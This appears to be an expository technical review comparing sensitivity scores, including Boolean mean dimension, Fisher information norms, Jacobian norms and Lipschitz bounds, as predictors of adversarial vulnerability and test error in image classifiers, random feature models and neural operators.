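Zhang and colleagues' own score measures how fast the whole set of predicted probabilities changes. It uses the input Fisher information matrix,

F = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

Here J is the Jacobian of the raw scores, Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged, p is the list of class probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The middle factor depends on the network's confidence, and all its entries approach zero as the network becomes certain of one class.

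If the input changes by a small δ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ δᵀFδ. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so the spectral norm of F measures how much the predictions can change when an attacker picks the worst direction.

With two classes, this norm is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the gap's derivatives. In the earlier example, the derivatives are 1 and 5, so the squared length is 1 + 25 = 26. If the network gives both classes a probability of 50%, the Fisher norm is 6.5, and a change of length 0.1 in the worst direction should produce a KL divergence of 0.0325. If the scores are linear, the exact value is 0.0322. The worst direction, (0.20, 0.98), is the one that changes the gap fastest, so F, unlike the raw-score Jacobian, does not count changes that all classes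 share.

Zhang and colleagues average the norm over a sample of images, and a higher average means greater sensitivity. They need no labels, because F weights the classes by the network's own probabilities. They also report the average of 1 divided by the norm, for which higher values should mean greater robustness. A few very confident predictions, whose norms are near zero, can dominate this average. If two images have norms of 1 and 0.0001, the average norm is about 0.5, but the average reciprocal is about 5,000. Of the four CIFAR-10 networks they compared, one had an average reciprocal of 97,686, and the other three had averages between 5 and 125.

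The spectral norm of F is at most twice the squared spectral norm of J times the largest value of p(1 − p) among the classes. Zhang and colleagues omit the factor of two in their main text but include it in their appendix proof. A network with scores x and −x shows that the factor is necessary. At x = 0, the spectral norm of F is 1, which equals the bound with the factor but exceeds the bound of 0.5 without it.

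Zhang and colleagues argue that weighting by confidence improves on plain Jacobian norms because a confident prediction indicates a stable region. That holds only if confidence reflects distance from the decision boundary. In the same network at x = 0.5, multiplying the scores by 10 reduces the Fisher norm from 0.79 to 0.018, although the attacker needs the same perturbation. A difference in Fisher norm between two networks could therefore reflect how training scaled their scores.

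The Fisher matrix of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 rows and columns, but its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a ten-by-ten matrix. Its spectral norm is therefore easy to compute once the ten gradients are available. Even so, Zhang and colleagues' calculation on 500 CIFAR-100 images took about three times as long as a 20-step PGD attack for ResNet18, and about a third longer for a vision transformer.

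They also propose a version for evaluators who can see only the output probabilities. It tries small changes in random directions and keeps the largest response. But an image has so many possible directions that random ones almost never come close to the worst. For ResNet18, the estimates with and without gradients were:

| Dataset | With gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 5.95 | 0.0056 |
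| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.0032 |

The order is the same, but the values computed without gradients are hundreds of times lower, and the ratio between the datasets falls from about 8 to less than 2. This version behaves more like a measure of average than worst-case sensitivity.

### The scores side by side

The labels "average-case" and "worst-case" can be ambiguous because a score may treat directions and inputs differently. The Fisher score, for instance, takes the worst direction at each image and then averages over images. In the table below, compute requirements are for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and "any" means the evaluator can use either generated inputs or real images.

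| Score | Probe inputs | Average or worst case | Local or global | Effect of multiplying raw scores by 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMD | Random values of ±1 | Average over inputs, changing one number at a time | Global: each change spans the full input range | None for raw scores; possible change for log-probabilities | 3,073 network evaluations per probe input |
| Frobenius norm, raw scores | Any | Average over directions, usually also over inputs | Local | 10 times larger | 10 backward passes per probe input |
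| Frobenius norm, probabilities | Any | Average over directions, usually also over inputs | Local | Smaller at confident predictions, larger near the boundary | 10 backward passes per probe input |
| Spectral norm, raw scores | Any | Worst direction at one input | Local | 10 times larger | 10 backward passes and a short matrix calculation per probe input |
| Lipschitz lower bound | Any; Khromov and Singh mainly use training images | Worst direction at the worst sampled input | Largest of many local values | 10 times larger | As for the spectral norm, but at many inputs |
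| Lipschitz upper bound | None | Limit on the worst direction at any input | Global | 10 times larger | One spectral norm per layer |
| Fisher score | Any; Zhang and colleagues use images from the task | Worst direction, averaged over inputs | Local | Smaller at confident predictions, larger near the boundary | 10 backward passes and a ten-by-ten eigenvalue problem per probe input |

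## Can average sensitivity reveal weakness to worst-case changes?

Average sensitivity can help rank similar networks by their weakness to adversarial perturbations, but that weakness also depends on other factors. The size of the perturbation an attack needs also depends on the margin it has to close, how sensitivity is distributed over the inputs, and how the perturbation's size is measured.

### The distance to a wrong answer

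Let g be the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score. The prediction changes if g falls below zero. A small perturbation changes g by approximately the sum, over all input numbers, of each number's change times the derivative of g with respect to that number. The attacker wants the perturbation that makes this sum as negative as the size limit allows.

Under an l2 limit of ε, the best choice is to move directly against the gradient of g, which lowers g by ε times the gradient's l2 norm. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the attacker moves every number by ε against the sign of its derivative. That lowers g by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is the gradient's l1 norm. Setting the drop equal to the margin gives

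distance to a wrong answer ≈ margin / (dual norm of the gradient of g)

The dual norm is the l2 norm for an l2 limit and the l1 norm for an l-infinity limit. If g has derivatives of 1 and 5, as in the earlier two-input example, a margin of 0.6 gives an l2 distance of 0.6/5.10 = 0.118 and an l-infinity distance of 0.6/6 = 0.1.

With more than two classes, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each rival class and keeps the smallest distance. The class with the second-highest score may not be the easiest to reach. For example, a rival 1 point behind with a gradient norm of 1 is at a distance of 1, while a rival 2 points behind with a gradient norm of 4 is at a distance of 0.5.

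For linear classifiers, the margin g divided by its gradient norm is exactly the distance to the boundary. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) gives a similar upper bound for other two-class networks. If the gradient norm is at least β everywhere in the region assigned to a class, every point in that region lies within g/β of the boundary. The distance is also at least g divided by its largest gradient norm, because g cannot fall faster than that norm allows. Both bounds depend on gradients across a region, but the formula uses only the gradient at the image, so it greatly overstates the distance where gradient masking makes that gradient tiny.

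### Two classifiers with identical sensitivity scores

Two linear classifiers take images of 784 pixels, with pixel values between −1 and +1. Each computes a weighted sum of the pixels and predicts a class from the sum's sign. The first gives one pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. The second gives every pixel a weight of 1/28. Both weight vectors have an l2 norm of 1, the second because 784 × (1/28)² = 1.

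| | One pixel | All 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| BMD | 1 | 1 |
| Jacobian norm, Frobenius or spectral | 1 | 1 |
| l2 distance at a score of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l-infinity distance at a score of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.018 |

The second classifier's weights have an l1 norm of 28, so at the same score, an l-infinity change 28 times smaller than the first classifier needs is enough to flip its decision. The spectral norm doesn't reveal this because it measures worst-case change under an l2 limit, not an l-infinity limit.

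The comparison depends on the two scores being equal. On random pixels of plus or minus one, both scores have a standard deviation of 1. But on an image whose pixels are all 0.5, the first score is 0.5 and the second is 14, so both classifiers have an l-infinity distance of 0.5. A measure computed from the network alone cannot distinguish these two cases because the difference is in the images.

A simpler way to change distance without changing sensitivity is to add a constant to the score. If we add 1.5 to the first classifier's score, its BMD and Jacobian norm are still 1, but an image that scored 0.5 now scores 2 and is four times as far from the boundary. The score is now positive for every permitted image, so no attack can succeed, but the classifier is useless because it always gives the same answer.

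### Random noise and the square root of the dimension

A perturbation changes a linear score only through its component along the weights. If the perturbation has length ε and a random direction in d dimensions, that component is typically ε/√d, because the squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/d. An attacker can point the whole perturbation along the weights, which makes the component ε and changes the score √d times as much as random noise typically does. This factor is about 28 for an MNIST image, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

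This factor alone does not prevent average sensitivity from ranking networks, because the factor is the same for every network with the same input size. Measuring the response to noise is also efficient. For a linear score, a thousand draws of Gaussian noise are enough to estimate the gradient's length to within about 2%.

Waiting for noise to cause an actual error is far less efficient. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered an image at distance ε from a flat decision boundary and drew perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it. The chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

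½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, noise of up to five times the distance to the boundary has at most a 3 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of crossing it. At ten times the distance, the chance is at most 1 in 10 million.

They then tested real networks. For each image they could attack, they drew 2,000 random perturbations of up to a stated multiple of the attack's length and recorded whether any changed the prediction. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and the table gives medians over pairs. The noise columns give shares of the attackable images.

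| Test images | Input numbers | Open to attack | Misclassified with noise up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not computed | 2.5% |

Noise usually failed at five times the attack's length, and on ImageNet it nearly always failed at ten times. But the CIFAR-10 figure of 40.6% is much higher than a flat boundary would allow, since 2,000 draws with a 1 in 10 million chance each give at most a 0.02% chance of success. The real boundaries may curve towards the images. The attacks may also have missed shorter perturbations, because each searched along a single direction. A true distance half as long would explain the result.

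Sutton and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be accurate and stable under random noise, yet vulnerable to attack. In their simplest model, the points of each class fill a ball of radius 1, and a flat boundary runs midway between the two centres. With 10,000 dimensions and each centre 0.05 from the boundary, their bounds imply that the classifier is right on at least 99.9998% of points, and that an attacker can change its answer on at least the same share with a perturbation of length 0.1. Random perturbations of up to that length produce a wrong answer at most 0.003% of the time.

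The margin hides the weakness from random noise. When Sutton and colleagues altered the model so that typical points moved closer to the boundary as the dimension grew, random noise kept a fixed chance of causing an error. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training on noisy images did little to reduce weakness to attacks, and accuracy fell sharply.

Much longer noise reveals a nearby boundary. If the boundary is flat, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines its distance. An error rate of 1% means that the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away. If that distance is 0.5, the usual l2 limit for CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.21 per input number and a total length of about 12. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) draws this connection and reports that even networks trained on noise make many errors in the noise around most CIFAR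 test images.

An attacker who can use only some directions falls between these extremes. For linear classifiers, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that an attack confined to m random directions out of d needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attack does. An attack confined to 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an ImageNet attack that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

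### How sensitivity grows with image size

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) applies the gradient argument to the loss. For small ε, an attack of size ε raises the loss by approximately ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. The paper examines how this norm depends on the number of inputs, d.

When a neuron is connected to all d pixels of an image, standard initialisation gives its weights a variance of 1/d, which keeps the typical size of its output the same for any d. Each weight is then about 1/√d in size. An l-infinity attack can change every pixel by ε and choose the signs so that the effects of all d weights add up, which moves the output by about d × ε/√d = ε√d.

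Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that untrained ReLU networks show the same growth across a wide range of architectures. The derivative of a class score with respect to a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. Extra connections create more paths, but initialisation shrinks each path's contribution, and the two effects cancel. The proof assumes that ReLU switches off half its inputs independently of the weights, and doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet.

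The Frobenius norm does not reflect this growth. At initialisation, the l2 norm of each score's gradient does not depend on d, while the l1 norm grows as √d. Going from 32-by-32 to 256-by-256 images multiplies d by 64, so the effect of an attack with a fixed l-infinity limit grows about eightfold while the Frobenius norm stays the same.

To see whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels and trained similar networks on four image sizes, from 32 to 256 pixels per side. The l1 norm of the loss gradient still grew as √d, and vulnerability rose with it, although accuracy was the same at every size. Training on images perturbed with PGD weakened the growth, which nearly disappeared at perturbation strengths that began to reduce accuracy. They found much the same dependence on size when they shrank larger photographs from 12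 groups of ImageNet classes.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on photographs and AI-generated images at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. Attacks again became easier as resolution rose, but not always as fast as √d growth implies. With equal margins, that growth would reduce the mean squared perturbation needed for an attack 39-fold over this range. On photographs of seeds, the perturbation needed to fool 90% of images fell about 30-fold for an adversarially trained EfficientNetV2 but only sixfold for an adversarially trained ResNet50. The paper does not establish whether the cause is the data's geometry or the networks' design.

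Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradient norms on training images don't reliably predict those on test images. After about 50 passes through the training data, the norm kept falling on training images and stopped depending on image size, but on test images it increased with further training and still scaled as √d. An evaluator who measured gradients only at training images would have concluded that the networks were becoming less sensitive.

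The test error rate was also misleading, because it kept falling throughout training even though vulnerability and the cross-entropy loss on test images both rose from about the 40th pass. Stopping training when that loss was lowest made the networks slightly less accurate but much harder to attack.

### Theorems about random networks

Theorists can work out both the margin and the gradient for a network with random weights. If an input of d numbers is scaled to length √d, the network's score and the length of its gradient are both typically about 1. The margin-over-gradient formula then gives a distance of about 1, which is 1/√d of the input's length. For an input of 3,072 numbers, that is less than 2%.

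*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step along the gradient is enough to change the sign of the score, provided the width is not exponentially large in d. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removed the limit on width and extended the result to deeper networks. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

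Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, uses a geometric argument to prove that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples. Rotating the input has the same effect as drawing a new random first layer. With an activation such as the hyperbolic tangent, which changes sign when its input does, positive and negative scores each cover half of the rotated inputs. In high dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that covers half the space, so an input whose score has the opposite sign must be nearby. The proof doesn't show how to find that input. The dimension in Daniely's bound is the number of channels at each position, so the bound is uninformative for an ordinary colour image, which has three.

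These theorems give a reason not to treat a low BMD as a sign of robustness. Hahn and colleagues' untrained hyperbolic-tangent networks had a mean dimension close to 1 because they were nearly linear, and near-linearity also allows an attack with a single gradient step to succeed. But the theorems can't be used to determine which of two trained networks is more vulnerable, since training changes both margins and gradients.

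### When average and worst-case sensitivity rise together

The best evidence for a link comes from another experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with one architecture but different defences, including gradient penalties and training on attacked images, each at several strengths. They attacked the networks under an l-infinity limit, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with larger average loss gradients were more vulnerable, and nearly all the networks fell on the same curve relating gradient size to vulnerability, whatever their defence.

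The l1 and l2 norms of the gradients were also almost proportional across these networks, so the l2 norm, which determines the response to random noise, predicted the response to an l-infinity attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute this to the derivatives for different pixels behaving like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size. The ratio between the norms changed with image size, so the same ratio cannot be used to compare networks that take images of different sizes.

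Their measure used test images and correct labels, so it was not a network-only score. The loss gradient depends on confidence, so it also carries some information about margins, which raw-score Jacobian norms and BMD lack.

A rough calculation suggests how BMD could still be informative. On random inputs of plus or minus one, the typical size of a score's variation is the standard deviation of the output, and the typical size of its gradient is about the square root of the total influence. If margins on real images are proportional to that standard deviation, the formula gives

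typical l2 distance ∝ √(variance / total influence) = 1/√BMD

Raising BMD from 1 to 4 would then halve the distance. The calculation depends on several conditions:

- Margins on real images keep the same proportion to the output's spread on random inputs in every network compared.
- Sensitivity on random inputs is representative of sensitivity on real images.
- Flipping a pixel across its full range has effects similar to those of many small changes.
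- For an l-infinity limit, the networks also distribute sensitivity over the pixels in a similar way.

Networks that share an architecture, input scale and training data are more likely to meet these conditions, but may not. Demyanenko and colleagues report that BMD is informative about vulnerability, based partly on a pixel-flipping experiment. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that as networks of one type get wider, their average Jacobian norms at training points peak at the interpolation threshold. Khromov and Singh's bounds on worst-case sensitivity peaked near the same point, so average and worst-case sensitivity can rise together within a family of networks.

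### How sensitivity is distributed over the inputs

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, compared four designs of neural operator, a network used in place of a slow physical simulation. The designs had similar total sensitivity but distributed it very differently. They predicted pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 numbers: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat entering at 100 points along a wall. All four had test errors between 1.3% and 1.5%.

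For each input i, let sᵢ be the length of the output change per unit change in that input. Roy and colleagues define the effective perturbation dimension as

(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

This measure is 1 if the network responds to only one input and 102 if it responds equally to all of them. For a single score, it is the squared ratio of the gradient's l1 norm to its l2 norm. It is 1 and 784 for the two linear classifiers above, which differed by a factor of 28, the square root of 784.

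The attacker could change only a few inputs, within physical limits, and succeeded if the prediction error exceeded 30%. The Frobenius norms in the table are approximate values calculated from the averages that Roy and colleagues report.

| Network | Effective dimension | Frobenius norm | Success changing 1 input | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 0.03 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
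| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 0.04 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.04 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.04 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

The last three networks have almost the same Frobenius norm, yet an attack on three inputs succeeded 94.5% of the time against one of them and 13.1% against another. Random changes to three inputs of S-DeepONet succeeded only 1.0% of the time. When the attack changed one input, it succeeded most often against the network whose sensitivity was most concentrated. Changing more inputs of POD-DeepONet added little, because nearly all its sensitivity was in one input. Its output is also a combination of 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong it can be, and a Jacobian measured at one point does not show this limit.

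Concentrated sensitivity is a weakness when the attacker can change only a few inputs. Under an l-infinity limit, the linear classifier with evenly distributed weights was weaker, but if the attacker may change only one pixel, the classifier that relies on a single pixel is weaker. At a score of 0.5, it still fails when that pixel changes by 0.5. The evenly weighted classifier would fail only if a single pixel changed by 14, which is seven times the whole pixel range. No measure that ignores the perturbation limit can rank the two classifiers correctly in both cases.

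An evaluator who computes BMD by sampling estimates each pixel's influence and then adds up the estimates. They could report how evenly the influence is distributed across pixels, as well as the total, without evaluating the network again.

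## Why does mean dimension peak when a simple model can just fit its data?

Boolean mean dimension (BMD) peaks at the interpolation threshold because a network that can only just fit its data needs large weights, and these amplify the nonlinear part of its output more than the linear part. Demyanenko and colleagues derive this for a random feature model, a two-layer network that is simple enough to analyse mathematically because its first layer is random and training changes only the second.

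### The model and its teacher

Each feature in the model is a random weighted sum of the inputs, passed through an activation function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The output is a weighted sum of the features, and its sign is the predicted class. Training chooses the weights on the features.

The labels come from a "teacher", another weighted sum of the inputs, whose sign gives the correct class. The sum itself is linear, so its BMD is 1, and a network that reproduced it perfectly would also have a BMD of 1.

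Training minimises the error on the examples plus a penalty on the squared weights, called regularisation. Demyanenko and colleagues let the numbers of inputs, features and training examples grow in fixed proportion, for instance with three examples per input. Chance differences between datasets then average out, and a few numbers are enough to describe almost every trained network.

### The replica method

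Demyanenko and colleagues find those numbers with the replica method, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets. It starts from a sum, Z, over all possible weights, in which weights that fit the data better count for more. The average of ln Z over random datasets determines the typical properties of the trained network, but averaging a logarithm is hard. Averaging Zⁿ is easier when n is a whole number, because Zⁿ describes n copies of the network, called replicas, trained on the same data. Physicists work out the average for whole n, then let n shrink to zero, where (Zⁿ − 1)/n approaches ln Z.

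This calculation is not a rigorous proof, because a formula that holds for whole numbers need not hold near zero, and because it assumes that all the copies are interchangeable. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) describes the method as heuristic but very successful in machine learning problems. For squared loss, Mei and Montanari's rigorous 2019 derivation of the model's test error curve provides independent support.

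### Linear and nonlinear parts

The calculation uses a second simplification. In a large random feature model, each feature behaves like a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise, where the noise stands for everything nonlinear. The output therefore has a linear part and a nonlinear part. If the activation is odd, meaning that it changes sign when its input does, the BMD is

M = 1 + (κ₂′ − κ₂) q / Q

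The symbols have these meanings:

- q is the average squared weight in the second layer.
- p is the average squared weight that each input effectively receives when the linear parts of all the features are added up.
- κ₁ is the activation's average slope, κ₂ its average squared value and κ₂′ its average squared slope, all for normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.
- Q is the variance of the output, κ₁²p + (κ₂ − κ₁²)q. The first term comes from the linear part and the second from the nonlinear part.

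Take the activation z + (z³ − 3z)/√6. Its linear and cubic parts are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 2. Its slope is 1 + 3(z² − 1)/√6, which has an average square of 1 + 3 = 4, so κ₂′ = 4. The formula becomes

M = 1 + 2q/(q + p)

This equals (1 × p + 3 × q)/(p + q), a weighted average in which the linear part counts as 1 and the cubic part as 3. The cubic part counts as 3 because cubing a sum of many inputs produces products of three inputs, and subtracting 3z removes the single-input terms.

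For tanh, the nonlinear part has an average interaction size of 3.56, but it accounts for only 7% of the output's variance when p and q are equal.

| Ratio of p to q | BMD, example activation | BMD, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| 1/10 | 2.82 | 2.09 |
| Near 0 | 3.00 | 3.56 |

Demyanenko and colleagues found that the formula agrees well with BMD estimates from random sampling. Rescaling the output does not change its BMD, so large weights raise BMD only if q grows faster than p.

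### Why the weights grow at the threshold

Suppose a model has two features and two training examples, (1, 1) with label +1 and (1, 1.01) with label −1. The only weights that fit both labels exactly are 201 and −200. If we add a third feature, equal to 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, the much smaller weights 0, 0 and 1 also fit both labels.

The same thing happens in large models. With squared loss and as many features as examples, exactly one set of weights fits the data perfectly, and some combination of features hardly varies across the training examples. The model needs huge weights on that combination to fit the part of the labels that depends on it. Rocks and Mehta (2021), in *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this as a direction in the training data that the model can barely express. They show that it makes test error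 peak even when the labels contain no noise.

These large weights mostly raise q rather than p. The linear parts of the features usually carry most of the variance, so a combination of features can have low variance only if its linear parts nearly cancel. Such cancellations are easy to find when there are more features than inputs. With three times as many, two thirds of the directions in weight space have no linear effect. In the tanh model with three examples per input, p falls to about 4% of q at the threshold, and BMD rises to 2.74.

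Demyanenko and colleagues find that, for squared loss with little regularisation, test error and BMD both peak where the number of features equals the number of training examples. With cross-entropy loss, both peaks move to the point where the model can first classify every training example correctly. This requires only outputs with the right sign, not exact values, so it can happen with fewer features than examples. Stronger regularisation flattens both peaks because it limits the weights. Demyanenko and colleagues also find similar peaks in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

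### When test error falls but BMD still peaks

When the regularisation is tuned to minimise test error at each model size, test error falls steadily as features are added, but Demyanenko and colleagues find that BMD still rises before declining towards 1.

Squared loss has an exact solution for large models, which makes it possible to put numbers on this. The table uses tanh and three examples per input:

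| Features per example | Test error, almost no regularisation | BMD | Test error, best regularisation | BMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 1.23 | 36% | 1.21 |
| 0.33 | 25% | 1.44 | 24% | 1.27 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.74 | 17% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 17% | 1.09 | 15% | 1.01 |

With the best regularisation, going from 0.1 to 0.33 features per example cuts test error by a third but raises BMD, so an evaluator who preferred the lower BMD would pick the worse network. The remaining peak is also well below the interpolation threshold, so it doesn't mark where the model starts to fit all its data.

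Demyanenko and colleagues attribute the remaining peak to the mismatch between a linear teacher and nonlinear features. The nonlinear part of each feature acts as noise, and a small model needs large weights to recover the teacher's linear rule despite it. A much larger model can average out the noise, so its BMD approaches the teacher's value of 1.

Minimising BMD can also harm accuracy. With one feature per example, the best regularisation gives a test error of 17% and a BMD of 1.10. Extremely strong regularisation lowers BMD to 1.05 but raises test error to 26%. Regularisation this strong stops the model from correcting for the uneven way random features represent the inputs, so the model copies the teacher less accurately even though its output is closer to linear.

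### A second peak without overfitting

BMD can also peak where the number of features equals the number of inputs. Demyanenko and colleagues find this peak when there are many more examples than inputs, and test error does not peak there.

The random first layer causes a peak when features and inputs are equal in number, because some combinations of features then have linear parts that almost cancel. The model can express part of the teacher's rule only through these combinations, so it gives them large weights, which raise q much more than p. With tanh, unlimited data and almost no regularisation, BMD is 1.23 at 0.3 features per input, 1.35 at one and 1.09 at three. A model with unlimited data cannot overfit, so this peak would be a false sign of overfitting.

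As regularisation increases, the peak at the interpolation threshold disappears before the second peak does. That fits the table above, where the best-regularised model has its highest BMD at 0.33 features per example, which is one feature per input. Demyanenko and colleagues don't expect the second peak in realistic deep networks, because such networks have too many parameters relative to their data.

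Test loss can also peak where BMD does not. When Demyanenko and colleagues added noise to the teacher's score, test loss had an extra peak where the number of examples equalled the number of inputs, but BMD did not.

### Sensitivity that more features do not cure

BMD approaches 1 as the random feature model grows, but the model does not become robust. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) measures sensitivity as the length of the input multiplied by the length of the output's gradient. To first order, this is proportional to the largest change in output an attacker can cause by moving the input a fixed fraction of its length. A model counts as robust if this sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows.

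Bubeck and Sellke had earlier shown that a model can fit noisy data smoothly only if it has more parameters than the number of examples times the number of inputs per example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that product is about 154 million. Meeting this condition does not guarantee robustness.

Bombari and colleagues prove that random feature models are not robust, however many features they have, because the models' sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples. The theorem assumes noisy labels, many more features than either examples or input dimensions, enough input dimensions relative to examples, and an activation whose average slope is not zero, such as tanh. The proof shows that fitting the label noise alone forces the gradient to be large.

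The results are compatible because BMD leaves out the factor that makes the sensitivity large. In Demyanenko and colleagues' model, the typical sensitivity is about

√(number of inputs × BMD × output variance)

With 3,072 inputs, a BMD of 1 and an output variance of 1, the sensitivity is about 55. If the output variance stays the same, raising BMD from 1.10 to 2.74 multiplies the sensitivity by 1.6. BMD can therefore reveal a real difference between two such models, but most of their sensitivity comes from the number of inputs and would remain even at the lowest possible BMD.

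BMD can even rank two activations in the opposite order to their sensitivity. Bombari and colleagues measured sensitivity on synthetic data with 1,000 inputs. With tanh, it levelled off as they added features, but with the activation z² it kept falling and was much lower. When every input is plus or minus one, squaring a weighted sum of inputs gives a constant plus products of two different inputs, so every model with the z² activation has a BMD of exactly 2. The tanh model has higher sensitivity, but its BMD tends to 1 as the model grows.

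They also study the neural tangent kernel model, which replaces a network with its linear approximation around its starting weights. For a two-layer network with an even activation, one that gives the same value for z and −z, they prove that sensitivity is at most of the order of

√(examples × inputs / parameters)

apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound holds when there are at least about as many neurons as examples, but not many more neurons than inputs. Adding parameters can therefore make this model robust, and about as many are enough as Bubeck and Sellke's condition requires. In experiments, sensitivity with z² kept falling as the model grew, while with tanh it levelled off at a value about ten times higher.

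However, the robust models, which are random feature and neural tangent kernel models with an even activation, give the same output for an input and its negative. A linear teacher gives those two inputs opposite labels, so neither model could do better than guessing on Demyanenko and colleagues' task. The bound on sensitivity holds for any labels of ordinary size, including labels that the model cannot learn to predict.

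### Later results on exact fitting

Bombari and colleagues' result concerns particular models, but Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a related result for every method that fits noisy training data exactly. Such a method can learn a smooth function at the best possible rate without an attack, but not under one. An attacker can move a test input onto a nearby training example, where the method has to reproduce a noisy label.

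The extra error depends on the largest noise among the training examples within the attacker's reach. If 100 examples are within reach, the largest noise is typically about 2.7 standard deviations. More data puts more examples within reach, so it can make an exactly fitted model less robust. This effect matters less for photographs, because a test image rarely has a training image within 8/255 of it at every pixel.

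BMD could miss this weakness completely. One construction that Peng and Yang allow follows a smooth estimate everywhere except at the training inputs, where it jumps to the noisy labels. Random probe inputs would almost never land on those points, so the measured BMD would be that of the smooth estimate.

The effect of model size also depends on which errors an evaluator counts. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) analyse a model that is equivalent to random features in the large-size limit. They train it on perturbed examples, with the best regularisation and perturbation size, and consider only attacks that leave the teacher's score unchanged.

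Over the plotted range of sizes, adding features reduced the share of inputs that the model got wrong under attack, including those it already got wrong without one. But the share it got right without an attack but wrong under one stayed about the same or rose slightly. With extremely many features, both trends reverse. Vulnerability does not simply follow the fall in BMD beyond the interpolation threshold in either case.

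## Do sensitivity scores follow test error in trained networks?

Sensitivity scores often follow test error if all the networks being compared fit their training data. Boolean mean dimension (BMD), Jacobian norms and Lipschitz bounds all tend to peak near the width at which test error peaks. But a network that has learned very little can have a low score and a high test error, and during training the score usually rises while the test error falls.

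### BMD in networks of increasing width

Demyanenko and colleagues trained three kinds of model at many widths and measured the training error, test error and BMD at each width. The random feature model classified digits as even or odd, and the other two models distinguished all ten classes.

| Model | Training data | Label noise | Runs per width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature model | 5,000 MNIST digits | 0% and 10% | 20 |
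| Two-layer network | 20,000 MNIST digits | 20% | 20 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 5 |

In every case BMD peaked near the width where the training error reached zero, which was also close to the test-error peak. It then fell and levelled off. In the random feature models it levelled off above 1, the value it approaches when the correct rule is linear. BMD fell faster with clean labels than with noisy ones. The comparison rests on the shapes of the curves, so it is better evidence about where the peaks are than about how closely BMD tracks test error at other widths.

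With clean labels, the random feature model's BMD peak was still easy to see, while its test-error peak was faint. BMD is therefore the better signal for locating the interpolation threshold, but it could mislead someone who wants to avoid errors, because models at the peak are hardly worse than those on either side of it.

Some families have no test-error peak. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), fully connected networks trained on 10,000 MNIST digits reached 89.7% test accuracy at width 8, 95.4% at the threshold and 96.9% far beyond it. If BMD peaked at the threshold in that family, choosing a narrower network to lower BMD would reduce accuracy.

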